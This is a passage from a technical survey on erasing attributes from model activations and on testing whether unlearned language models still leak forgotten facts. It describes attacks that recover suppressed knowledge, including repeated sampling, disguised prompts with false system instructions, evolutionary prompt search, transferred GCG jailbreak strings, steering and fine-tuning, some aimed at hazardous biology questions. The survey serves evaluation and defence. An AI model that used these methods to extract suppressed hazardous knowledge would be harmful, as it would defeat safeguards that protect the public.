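Results on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, show how the three situations differ. After LEACE, the linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data for every pair of attributes. On new photographs, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the vision model, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear guarantee held roughly on new data but did not stop a modest nonlinear attacker from recovering the attributes.

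### What happens when another classifier reads the output

Developers usually feed the erased activations into another classifier or the rest of the network, and the linear guarantee may not hold for the outputs.

With two classes, passing a probe test gives fairly good assurance. Ravfogel and colleagues' two-class result covers predictors that report only two fixed probabilities. They proved that if no such predictor can recover the class from the original activations, then none can recover it from the yes-or-no output of another, because a single predictor of the same kind, reading the original activations, could replace the two.

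They also have a version for accuracy. Suppose men and women are equally common and no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy. Then any linear yes-or-no classifier built on the activations outputs yes for men and for women at rates within four percentage points of each other, because a larger gap would let it predict gender with more than 52% accuracy. LEACE does not guarantee this 52% limit, because some linear rules can beat chance even when the two groups' average activations are equal.

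With more classes the protection can fail completely, as the earlier example of four clusters showed. For the two signs, a four-class classifier that leaks Z could compute these scores:

α(A + B), α(B − A), −α(A + B), α(A − B)

At the point (+1, +1) the four scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, a softmax gives the first class a probability of 99.5%, and by symmetry each of the other three points gets its own class. Each score averages zero over the records with Z = +1 and over those with Z = −1, as guardedness requires. The largest score identifies the quadrant, so a second linear classifier can recover the full bit about Z by predicting +1 for the first and third classes. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise this to any data that flat boundaries can divide into regions with one attribute value each.

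They then looked for such leaks in Bias in Bios. They used RLACE, which trains a linear predictor and a projection against each other, to hide gender in BERT's activations until linear classifiers did at most 2% better than always guessing the more common gender. Ordinary classifiers for 15 pairs of professions revealed little about gender. But when the researchers trained a multiclass classifier to leak gender, four to eight classes were enough to recover it perfectly. The result shows what an adversary could extract rather than what a typical product would reveal, because nobody would train a profession classifier that way.

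Two linear classifiers with a choice between them form a small neural network, so a nonlinear probe can also find this kind of leak. A language model's own layers can do the same kind of nonlinear computation. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) outputs 1 at (+1, +1) and 0 at the other three points. Its average is ½ when Z = +1 and 0 when Z = −1, so a linear probe on the next layer can detect Z even if a linear probe on the previous layer could not.

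To erase an attribute throughout a network, *LEACE* fits each layer's eraser to the activations produced by the already altered layers below. Removing part-of-speech information this way raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently relied on linearly readable part-of-speech information. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

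### Kernels and adversaries

One defense against nonlinear probes is a kernel eraser, which maps each activation to a longer list of features, such as all the products of two entries, and erases linearly within that list. (A kernel is a function that computes the inner product of two such lists without writing them out, so the lists can be infinite.) For the two signs, the list of products includes AB, which is Z, and the eraser removes it.

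Suppose three entries of the activations, A, B and C, are independent random signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and Z is their product, ABC. Z has zero covariance with A, B, C, AB, AC and BC. An eraser that considers only single entries and products of two therefore leaves the activations unchanged, and a probe that can multiply three entries recovers Z perfectly. Real erasers use richer kernels, but *LEACE* notes that researchers found an eraser fitted with one kernel protected poorly against others. Even when a probe uses the same features as the eraser, the defence covers only linear functions of them, so a nonlinear function may still recover the erased information.

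Adversarial erasers replace the fixed list with a network trained to predict Z from an encoder's output. The encoder is trained at the same time to raise this adversary's loss while keeping its output useful for some task. When training stops, the encoder has been shown to resist only one adversary, with one architecture, in its final state. A new classifier trained from scratch on the frozen encoder's output often recovers Z. The earlier experiments on fair representations follow the same pattern, since features that resisted one family of attackers leaked to another.

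*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* tests the older nonlinear methods on versions of BERT fine-tuned for three tasks. The best of them left gender or race 12 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance.

### Obliviator

Obliviator targets dependence itself, using a measure called the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). LEACE sets the covariance between the attribute and each entry of the activation to zero. HSIC adds up squared covariances between functions of the activation and functions of the attribute, over an infinite family of smooth functions. For a suitable kernel, called characteristic, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. The estimate from n records is

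(1/n²) · trace(KHLH)

Here K holds the similarity of every pair of activations, L holds the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. The estimate is large when records with the same label have activations that are more alike than average.

The example of the two signs shows why HSIC detects more than covariance does. A Gaussian kernel gives two points a similarity of 1 if they coincide, a if they differ in one sign and a² if they differ in both, with a between 0 and 1. A point's average similarity to the two points with the same value of Z, itself and the opposite corner, is (1 + a²)/2. Its similarity to each of the two points with the other value of Z is a. The difference, (1 − a)²/2, is positive, so HSIC detects the dependence. With the plain inner product as the kernel, both averages are zero and HSIC does not detect it.

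Obliviator alternates between two steps. It first trains a small encoder to lower the HSIC between the encoder's output and the unwanted attribute, while keeping the HSIC high between that output and the original activations, as well as the task labels if the developer has them. It then looks for functions of the output that covary with the content worth keeping but not with the attribute. Those functions provide the input to the next round.

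Obliviator's developers train fresh probes after each round of erasure and plot accuracy on the task against accuracy on the attribute. This utility-erasure curve shows how much task accuracy is lost with each further step. Obliviator reduced the probes' accuracy on the attribute to roughly chance in all the main experiments, which the rival methods did not.

Whether a removal method passes can depend on the choice of probes. When Obliviator's developers tried a single, deeper encoder without the repeated rounds, their neural-network probes performed at chance, which would normally count as a pass. A support vector machine, which classifies a record by its similarity to training examples, recovered the attribute from the same vectors with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks matched it once the developers reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had been present and the networks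 had failed to learn to extract it. Testing with the networks alone would have understated the attribute's recoverability by some 25 percentage points or more. The developers therefore report the best result from ten probes, three neural networks and seven support vector machines.

The last traces of information took the longest to remove. For BERT's activations on biographies, lowering the accuracy of gender probes from 99.4% to 70% took 22 seconds of computing time, while lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds. How much useful information was lost depended on the model and the data. The loss was smaller for activations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than for BERT's, especially when the eraser used the profession labels.

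The loss in task accuracy also depended on how closely the attribute was tied to the task. In one experiment the task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the attribute was whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English, as a stand-in for race. When the dialects were spread evenly across happy and sad tweets, reducing accuracy on dialect to 55% lowered accuracy on mood only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of happy tweets were in one dialect and 80% of sad tweets in the other, accuracy on mood fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

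The Obliviator paper attributes the drop in mood accuracy to the skewed sample, which distorts the estimate of HSIC. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, though. If a mood classifier is right with probability s and its mistakes are unrelated to dialect, then in data with this skew its answers identify the dialect correctly with probability 0.2 + 0.6s. Holding that probability to 55% limits s to about 58% for any eraser, which is very close to the measured accuracy.

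### An encoder and a decoder

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, keeps HSIC as the measure of leakage but changes how the eraser preserves everything else. An encoder e turns the activation X into an erased vector X′. A decoder d then receives X′ together with the true value of Z and tries to rebuild X. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ · HSIC(X′, Z)

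Because the decoder receives Z directly, the encoder does not need to store Z but must store whatever else the decoder needs. The constant λ sets how heavily leakage is penalized.

The method comes with a theorem, which assumes that some process generates each activation as X = f(U, Z), where U is everything about the input other than the attribute. It needs four conditions:

- No two combinations of U and Z produce the same activation.
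- U and Z are independent.
- The decoder rebuilds X perfectly.
- X′ and Z are independent in the whole population, not just in the sample.

Then X′ keeps as much information about X as any vector independent of Z possibly could. The proof rests on an identity for any vector that is computed from X and independent of Z:

I(X; X′) = H(X|Z) − H(X|X′, Z)

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero, and the rest does not depend on the eraser.

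All the protection in this theorem comes from the fourth condition, because a vector that is independent of Z by definition gives a probe no information about Z. The theorem also shows that nothing else of value was lost. However, training uses estimates from a finite sample and, as the developers say, may not reach the ideal conditions. The second condition is also doubtful for the main dataset, because the share of women varies by profession.

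One experiment tested how much that matters with artificial data in which one of three hidden quantities depended on the attribute to an adjustable degree. A neural-network probe for the attribute performed near chance at every level of dependence. As the dependence grew, the eraser removed more of the dependent quantity, but it left the other two almost intact.

In practice, the method lost much less profession accuracy than Obliviator. On BERT's activations for biographies, with gender probes at about 56% accuracy (always answering "male" scores about 54%), the method kept profession accuracy at roughly 74%. Obliviator kept it at about 56% without using profession labels and 61% with them. The method's developers ran this comparison themselves, but they found a similar advantage on activations from three other language models.

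### Independence is the limit

Independence means zero mutual information, so no probe of X′ can do better than guessing, whatever its size or training. Establishing independence would make every other test of X′ alone unnecessary. It would not cover an attacker with access to other activations as well. The later layers of a language model normally have that access, because they combine the activations of many tokens.

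However, running probes cannot establish independence. Suppose Z is the product of fifty fair signs. The signs completely determine Z, but extending the HSIC calculation from two signs to fifty gives a value below 10⁻¹⁵, which no realistic sample could distinguish from zero. A neural network trained in the usual way would very probably fail to predict Z as well. Yet an attacker who suspected that Z was a product of some of the signs could work out which ones by solving simultaneous equations from about sixty labelled examples. Obliviator addresses this by assuming that any dependence is smooth, and any estimate from limited data needs some assumption of that sort. It also approximates the kernel with a few thousand random features to save computing, and a finite list of features cannot detect every kind of dependence.

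An adversary could make an attribute harder to remove by encrypting it. *LEACE* suggests that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it, so an encrypted attribute might be infeasible both to find and to remove selectively. *LEACE* also conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker without ruining the activations, unless the developer knows in detail how the data was generated.

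Nobody has deliberately encrypted gender in real activations, so if several different kinds of nonlinear probes fail to recover it, that is still decent evidence that attackers using similar methods and similar amounts of data would also fail.

### Leakage among people with the same label

Even true independence between X′ and Z guarantees protection only against an attacker who has nothing but X′. He and colleagues give an example similar to the earlier one in which the attacker already knew one of the two signs. If the label D for an authorised task and the sensitive attribute Z are independent fair signs, their product is independent of Z, but it reveals Z to anyone who knows D.

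When D and Z are associated, as a collapsed lung and a chest tube are, any release that is independent of Z but still carries information about D must reveal something about Z to a person who knows D. The linear version of this conflict, between the two audits described earlier, follows from how covariance splits up:

Cov(X′, Z) = average covariance within each diagnosis + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

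Here q is the share of patients with a collapsed lung, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of patients with and without a collapsed lung who have a tube, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of those two groups. LEACE makes the left side zero. If tubes are more common among patients with collapsed lungs and the two average vectors still differ, the last term is not zero. The covariance within the diagnoses must then cancel it, so that covariance is not zero either.

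He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of the others. A score that averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, and is otherwise unrelated to tubes, would average 0.88 in the tube group and 0.11 in the other. To equalise these averages while separating the diagnoses equally well in both groups, an eraser has to lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77 relative to other patients with the same diagnosis. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can look for that shift.

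The table gives AUCs for one model's vectors, before and after erasure. TC-LEACE is the variant that equalises averages within each diagnosis.

| What the reader tries to predict | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the vector alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
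| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUC of 0.886, so the 0.804 after LEACE is the misleadingly clean audit result mentioned earlier. LEACE also made it much harder for a linear classifier to detect collapsed lungs but barely affected a neural network's ability to do so. This suggests that LEACE mostly hid information from linear classifiers, including those used for legitimate diagnosis.

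Estimation error does not explain all of the leakage. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors they released, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. With TC-LEACE, these scores fell to 0.502 and 0.483, about the same as guessing. But a neural network still scored 0.655 within diagnoses, because TC-LEACE also guarantees protection only against linear attackers. The medical evidence covers only one pair of attributes, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung.

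Another eraser made the leakage worse. It subtracts from each vector the average difference between patients with and without tubes, depending on whether the patient has a tube. Much of this difference is due to collapsed lungs, so the subtraction moves patients with tubes away from others with the same diagnosis. In the vectors of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube within a diagnosis rose from 0.803 to 0.946 after erasure.

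## What can prompts recover, and what does access to activations add?

An attacker who can only send text can repeat a question, reword it, or search for a prompt that works better. Results for unlearned models depend heavily on how many queries the attacker can make.

### Repeated sampling

Unlearning benchmarks usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, while chatbots normally draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. An answer that greedy decoding never produces may therefore appear if someone asks often enough. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each reply has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 replies.

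Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured this by drawing 200 replies to each question. If c of n replies reveal the answer, the estimated chance that a random set of k replies includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The table gives the average over TOFU questions for versions of LLaMA-3.2-1B. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is a common unlearning method that lowers the probability of the forget-set answers relative to the original model.

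| Version of the model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

The version that never trained on the forgotten authors still gave an accepted answer to 62.2% of the questions within 128 replies, so many of the answers must be easy to guess. The evidence that NPO left knowledge behind is the 12-point gap between that score and the 74.5% measured after NPO. The MUSE news data also contain an answer that a model can guess. One question asks which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A version of LLaMA2-7B trained without the article gave the correct number, 669, in at least one of 64 replies.

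Reisizadeh and colleagues built RULE as a defence for this test. It collects the model's revealing replies, adds them to the forget set and trains against them. The defended model scores 0.041, far lower than a model that knows nothing about the authors. This is good for a developer who fears disclosure, but the model no longer behaves like one that never learned the facts. In principle, a patient attacker could look for the plausible answer that never appears.

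Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, leakage hardly rose with the number of replies when p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, which evens out the probabilities, but it rose steeply when p was 1. Anyone who makes a removal claim about repeated questions should therefore state which settings the attacker can choose.

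### Eight kinds of prompt

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (*Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, 2026) tested what an attacker gains by varying the wording of prompts. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct unlearn two TOFU authors (40 questions in total), then ran eight suites of attacks on the model. These included direct questions, role-play, appeals to authority, false system instructions, hypothetical questions and text for the model to complete. One language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. Another scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

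The attacks targeted four unlearning methods: RMU, NPO, and two variants of NPO. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. Averaged over the suites, the attacks succeeded 73% of the time against NPO, 75% against SimNPO and AltPO, and 84% against RMU, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. Yet SimNPO had scored 0.999 out of 1 on Forget Quality, the standard measure, which uses ordinary questions to compare a model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model trained without it.

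Disguising the question helped only slightly at best. Direct questions succeeded 80% of the time on average, while appeals to authority and false system instructions reached about 87%, and multiple choice only 53%. The four methods often failed on different questions, and the correlation between the leakage scores of any two was at most 0.29. A prompt's success on one unlearned model is therefore a poor predictor of its success on another.

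Some of the successes are doubtful. A person who checked ten replies without seeing the automatic judge's verdicts agreed with it on seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak, and in the third it had missed a real leak. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the gap between the measures with a question about the birthplace of a fictitious author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The SimNPO model answered "Kuwait City, Kuwait", which matches the reference, but anyone might guess that from the name. A success rate of 75% therefore reflects guesses and judging errors as well as remembered facts.

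Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without disguise. Of 1,116 replies, 33 (2.95%) passed the threshold for leakage, and none were in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. This test scored leakage by word overlap with the reference answer instead of using the judge, so they warn against comparing the two rates directly.

### Searching with feedback

An adaptive attacker uses each reply to decide what to try next. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) automates this with an evolutionary search. An attacking model writes many variants of a question, a scoring step ranks the replies by how much they reveal, and the attacking model rewrites the best variants. The search runs for at most five rounds and tries up to 4,220 prompts per question.

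On TOFU, with 20 authors to forget, ordinary questions recovered 2% of the answers from a SimNPO model, 1,000 random replies recovered 45%, and the search recovered 60%. For RMU, the figures were 0.25%, 1.75% and 16.5%. On 100 biology questions from WMDP, the search reached 93% on a model trained to reply that it didn't know, but only 33% on SimNPO. The ranking of methods changed between benchmarks. SimNPO resisted the search better than NPO on WMDP (33% vs. 60%) but less well on TOFU (60% vs. 36%), although the two methods had similar scores on standard measures of forgetting.

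These percentages describe an unusual attacker, because the search is given the correct answer and stops as soon as one reply contains it. An attacker who did not know the answer would have thousands of replies and no way to tell which was right. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, where a model that picked among four options at random would hit the correct one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time. The search is therefore better evidence that some prompt elicits the answer than that an ignorant attacker could learn it.

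The attacking model might also include the answer in the prompt. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) abandoned another automated search method because they could filter out prompts that stated the answer, but not those that gave indirect clues. REBEL runs the same risk because it gives its attacking model the answer.

### Prompts found with the weights

Diamant and colleagues compared jailbreaks that require access to the weights with jailbreaks that need only text. They applied five unlearning methods to two models, Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, and scored every attack by the option the model rated most likely. They also wrote 100 harmless biology questions close to the hazardous material, to see what else the unlearning had damaged.

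Their attack with access to the weights used an enhanced version of GCG, the token-string search described earlier, to find a string that makes the unlearned model's activations resemble the original model's. The attacker needs both sets of weights to find the string, but anyone can then paste it in front of a question. The two text-only attacks were a fixed dialogue containing invented replies attributed to the model and a scripted conversation that approaches the subject over five turns.

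The table shows percent accuracy on biology. ELM trains a model to avoid the words it associates with expertise. OrthoGrad removes the part of each forgetting update that would interfere with the retain set.

| Model and method | Plain question | GCG | Fixed dialogue | Five-turn conversation | Nearby harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 69 | – | – | – | 100 |
| Llama, RMU | 25 | 28 | 26 | 25 | 26 |
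| Llama, ELM | 33 | 49 | 26 | 25 | 48 |
| Llama, SimNPO | 26 | 60 | 25 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama, OrthoGrad | 27 | 62 | 25 | 25 | 38 |
| Zephyr, original | 66 | – | – | – | 98 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 32 | 36 | 31 | 26 | 47 |
| Zephyr, ELM | 27 | 49 | 46 | 54 | 28 |

GCG and the text-only attacks differed most on OrthoGrad. GCG raised the OrthoGrad model's accuracy from 27% to 62%, close to the original model's 69%, while the text-only attacks recovered nothing. GCG used one string for the whole set of questions, so the string itself probably didn't supply that many answers.

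The failure of the text-only attacks is weaker evidence of removal than it looks. They used far fewer prompts per question than REBEL, which used 4,220. Several unlearned Llama models also scored exactly 24.67% or 24.74% under quite different dialogues, as we would expect if they gave the same letter for almost every question. The dialogues may have stopped these models from answering sensibly, in which case the scores don't show whether the knowledge was still there.

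On Llama, RMU resisted GCG but also reduced accuracy on the harmless questions from 100% to 26%, about what guessing would give, and on MMLU from 60% to 40%. On Zephyr, RMU held GCG to 36% and preserved nearly all of the model's MMLU score, but it halved accuracy on the harmless questions.

ELM on Zephyr was the main exception to the advantage of attacks that use the weights. The fixed five-turn conversation scored 54%, against 49% for GCG, and putting solved biology questions from school and college exams before the hazardous question scored 56%. With solved examples from the harmless set, the model's accuracy on the other harmless questions rose from 28% to 93%, so ELM had evidently suppressed a good deal of ordinary biology that the right context could bring back. For RMU on Zephyr, the conversation also beat GCG on cybersecurity, but only by 31.8% to 31.0%, and plain questions already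 scored 30.4%.

Keeping the unlearned weights private may not be enough to stop prompt attacks, because an attacker can search for a prompt on one model and use it on another. Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, searched for attack strings using only the model as it was before unlearning, then tried them on ten unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The strings worked almost as well as those found on the unlearned models. The effect was moderate: even the best attack raised the word-overlap score by only about 15 points over no attack. Still, if a company unlearns something from an openly available model and serves the result through an API, attackers can use the original model to search for prompts.

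### How the output can hide an activation

A fact may remain in the activations even if no prompt brings it out. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh and colleagues proved a theorem showing how this can happen at the network's last step.

Let R be the activation that enters the output table W, let S be the secret, and let Z be the next token. The network computes one score per token, V = WR + b, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same number to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. If moving R along some direction v raises all the scores equally, the output therefore gives no sign of the move. For a direction v of length 1, the theorem measures how nearly this holds by

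ε = min over λ of ‖Wv − λ**1**‖_∞

where **1** is a vector of ones and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. The proof splits the activation into parts:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ

Here r₀ is the average activation and μ_S is the average displacement along v for a given secret. The term ζ is the remaining variation along v, and ξ is everything in other directions. Suppose that ζ is Gaussian with variance τ², and that ζ and ξ together are independent of the secret and of the context C, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Then

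I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power, which equals the variance when μ_S is Gaussian. If μ_S is Gaussian with a variance of 1, τ² is 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the activation carries at least 3.3 bits about the secret, while the next token carries at most 0.00014 bits. The activation bound depends on the layers before W, while the token bound depends on how W responds to v, so training can push the token bound towards zero without changing the activation bound.

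The two bounds are not quite comparable, because only the second holds the context fixed. In an ordinary network the context determines the activation, so once the context is fixed, ζ cannot vary and the output cannot carry any further information about S, whatever W is. The argument still holds if we drop C from the second bound. The same proof then gives I(S; Z) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S), provided that ζ and ξ are independent of S.

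The theorem shows that a model's activations can carry information about the secret even when its output reveals none, but not that any real unlearning method works this way. It also covers only the mix of contexts that the tester considers. A new prompt may lead the earlier layers to represent the secret in a direction that does affect W's output, which is one way to picture a successful jailbreak.

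*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates a similar effect in a very small network. An output unit with a ReLU gives zero whenever its score is below a threshold, so training can push all the scores for one feature below that threshold without changing their order. Restoring a single constant to its value from before the suppression partly exposed the feature again. When the internal representation could also adapt, restoring the constant had no effect. The paper cautions that it does not establish that unlearning in language models works the same way.

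### Probes that write whole answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues used generative probes to look for hidden facts in real models. For each layer, the probe starts as a copy of the network's output table and learns to produce forget-set answers from that layer's activations. They trained each probe on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

Li and colleagues found that linear probes did only slightly better than chance after RMU, but the generative probe recovered substantial hazardous content from the same kind of model. The generative probe is a copy of the output table, so it is also linear at each step, and the two probes differ mainly in their task. In a multiple-choice test, the probe has to rank four options at a single position, and a small disturbance can spoil the ranking. A generative probe predicts every word of the answer, and each word it writes goes back into the network,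 which then computes the next activation. Linear probes may therefore succeed at one task even if they fail at another.

This also reversed the apparent order of the methods. RMU appeared to remove more knowledge than SimNPO or NPO when judged by multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions (31.2%, against 41.6% and 42.5%), but it leaked considerably more to the generative probes. Models trained with SimNPO, NPO or GradDiff (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set) revealed almost nothing in their written replies, but probes on their inner layers still recovered a good deal.

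The other benchmarks gave similar results. On TOFU, nearly all the methods leaked more from some inner layer than from the output. On MUSE's news articles, the unlearned models reproduced almost none of the text word for word, yet the probes recovered significant passages from several layers.

The probe could pick up some facts, or at least a good style of guessing, from its training answers rather than from the model. An output table for a model of this kind has hundreds of millions of entries, and on TOFU the probe trains on other questions about the same authors. Training the same probe on a model that never saw the authors would show how much it learns this way.

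### Training against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also built a defence, PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). It trains probes on four layers while it changes the model to make those probes fail. The model's loss is

L_forget + α·L_retain − (β/4)·L_probe

where L_probe is the sum of the lowest losses that the four probes can reach, and α and β set the balance. The minus sign rewards the model for making the best probes worse. PARS added about two hours to the training time in each experiment.

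The gains were mostly modest. On TOFU, the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 replies was 73.7% after PARS, compared with 75.9% after NPO and 84.3% before unlearning. In the same set-up, *Leak@k* reports 56.5% for a model that never trained on the forgotten authors, so PARS closed about 38% of the gap between the original model and that one. Against a GCG attack on questions the search had not used, the word-overlap score was 0.198 for PARS and 0.219 for NPO.

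On the news articles, 64 replies gave a leakage score of 80.6 with PARS and 83.3 with the best competing method. The clearest advantage came after a short fine-tuning attack of 75 steps, which brought the score for word-for-word recall back up to 26.8 with PARS and 39.5 with the best competing method. This suggests that suppressing what probes can read also makes the text harder to relearn, but PARS did not remove the text.

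PARS shares a weakness with the adversarial attribute erasers discussed earlier, because it trains against probes of a chosen kind on chosen layers. After PARS, a probe on layer 28 failed to find the year of the stag party that Paul O'Grady hosted for Elton John and David Furnish, but layer 28 was one of the four layers PARS had trained against. Fresh probes of other kinds, on other layers, would be a harder test.

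### Changing the activations

Steering can test whether the rest of the network is still able to use a fact, which a probe cannot show.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that takes its steering vectors from a second model. The researchers first made this auxiliary model unlearn a different set of fictitious authors and recorded how unlearning changed its activations at each layer. They then used these differences to counteract unlearning in the target model. The attack recovered facts about the target's own forgotten authors across several models and unlearning methods. Vectors computed from English and Chinese questions worked about equally well.

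The steering vectors in this design came from questions about other people, so the specific facts must have come largely from the target model rather than from the vectors. The vectors seem to capture something general about what unlearning does to a network. However, the attacker needs the model from before unlearning, and the reported leakage is a worst case in which the attacker has tuned the steering strength as well as possible.

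*SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) tested a defence that modifies activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features seem to correspond to recognisable topics. The defence holds the biology features at fixed values while the model runs, so that the model answers hazardous questions wrongly. To exclude lucky guesses, the study kept only WMDP questions that the original model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. It then examined 91 cases in which the defence had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

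The study optimised a change to the activations after the defence had acted, which restored the correct option in almost all of these cases without altering the features that the defence held fixed. The defence had therefore blocked one route to the answer and left others open. It is less clear how much this reveals about stored knowledge, because the optimisation aims at the correct option from the start. An attacker with enough control over the activations might push the model towards a wrong option just as easily. If so, the experiment would show how much control the attacker has, but little about what information remains in the model.

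### Looking for knowledge without attacking

Attacks take a lot of resources, so a developer might hope to detect knowledge from the activations alone. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The method runs a question that names a subject, runs it again with the name replaced, and subtracts the second activation from the first, which cancels much of the effect of grammar and phrasing. The differences from many questions should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it does not.

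In all ten models tested, the measure distinguished knowledge of Harry Potter from the lack of knowledge about TOFU's invented authors. This is an easy contrast between a world-famous subject and one that did not exist. Partial knowledge of an obscure subject or a technical field may be much harder to detect.

Peleg and colleagues then tested whether the scatter left after unlearning predicts how well attacks work, using about 45 usable runs across three models, three subjects and five unlearning methods. When the attacker put example questions and answers in the prompt, more scatter went with less recovery (rank correlation −0.51). For steering and GCG, more scatter, by related measures, went with more recovery (+0.48 and +0.45). Correlations of this size account for only about a quarter of the variation in rank.

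They suggest, but have not tested, that examples in the prompt work only if there is a single coherent direction to revive, while steering and GCG can exploit a representation that offers many directions. Whatever the cause, the change of sign makes the measure less useful as a substitute for running attacks. A developer who scattered the activations further to resist examples in the prompt might make steering easier.

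## How is a fine-tuning attacker's budget measured, and how large a budget do defences withstand?

An attacker who has the weights can train the model further, as well as prompt and steer it. Enough training will restore any capability, so testers measure how much is needed.

### Recovery time

Rosati and colleagues give a formal definition. Let θ₀ be the released weights, θ_t the weights after t updates, L(θ) the average loss on the attacker's data, and ε the loss that counts as success. The recovery time is

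τ = min{ t : E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε }

where E averages over the random parts of the attack, such as the order of the examples. If the loss never falls that low, τ is infinite.

The recovery time τ is defined for one attack protocol, which fixes the weights the attacker trains, the learning rate (the size of each update), the optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into updates) and how the attacker draws examples. For a family of attacks, τ is the recovery time of the fastest attack. A test that stops after 500 updates can therefore show only that τ is above 500 for the protocols the tester ran.

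The loss alone can also mislead. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) retrains models on five forgotten examples and counts the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on the forgotten material. Models treated with two of the unlearning methods reached 90% sooner than models retrained from scratch without that material, which suggests that some of it had survived. A third method, SCRUB, reached 90% in four or five passes, but the model's accuracy on everything else was 0%, so an attacker would have gained little from it. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an attack as successful only if the forbidden capability ends above one threshold and ordinary performance stays above another.

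A long recovery time does not prove removal either. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned it on a version of the grammar with some rules deleted. The longer this fine-tuning lasted, the more updates the network needed to relearn the deleted rules. The paper attributes the delay to deeper suppression, since the fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable.

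### What a count of updates leaves out

"Resists 500 steps" describes only one part of the attacker's budget. The learning rate alone can change the count tenfold. In a one-parameter example from Rosati and colleagues, each update multiplies the loss by (1 − γ)², where γ is the learning rate, so

τ = ⌈ ln(L₀/ε) / (−2 ln(1 − γ)) ⌉

with L₀ the loss at release. Cutting the loss to a hundredth takes 230 updates if γ is 0.01 and 22 if it is 0.1. Large networks are less forgiving, because a high learning rate can wreck the model, so a real attacker has to search for a rate that is fast and safe.

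The amount of training in an update also varies. An update may process four examples or 64, and each example may be a sentence or several pages long. The attacker chooses which weights to train. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, while LoRA, which needs less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small tables of numbers that it adds to them. A defence may stop one method but not the other.

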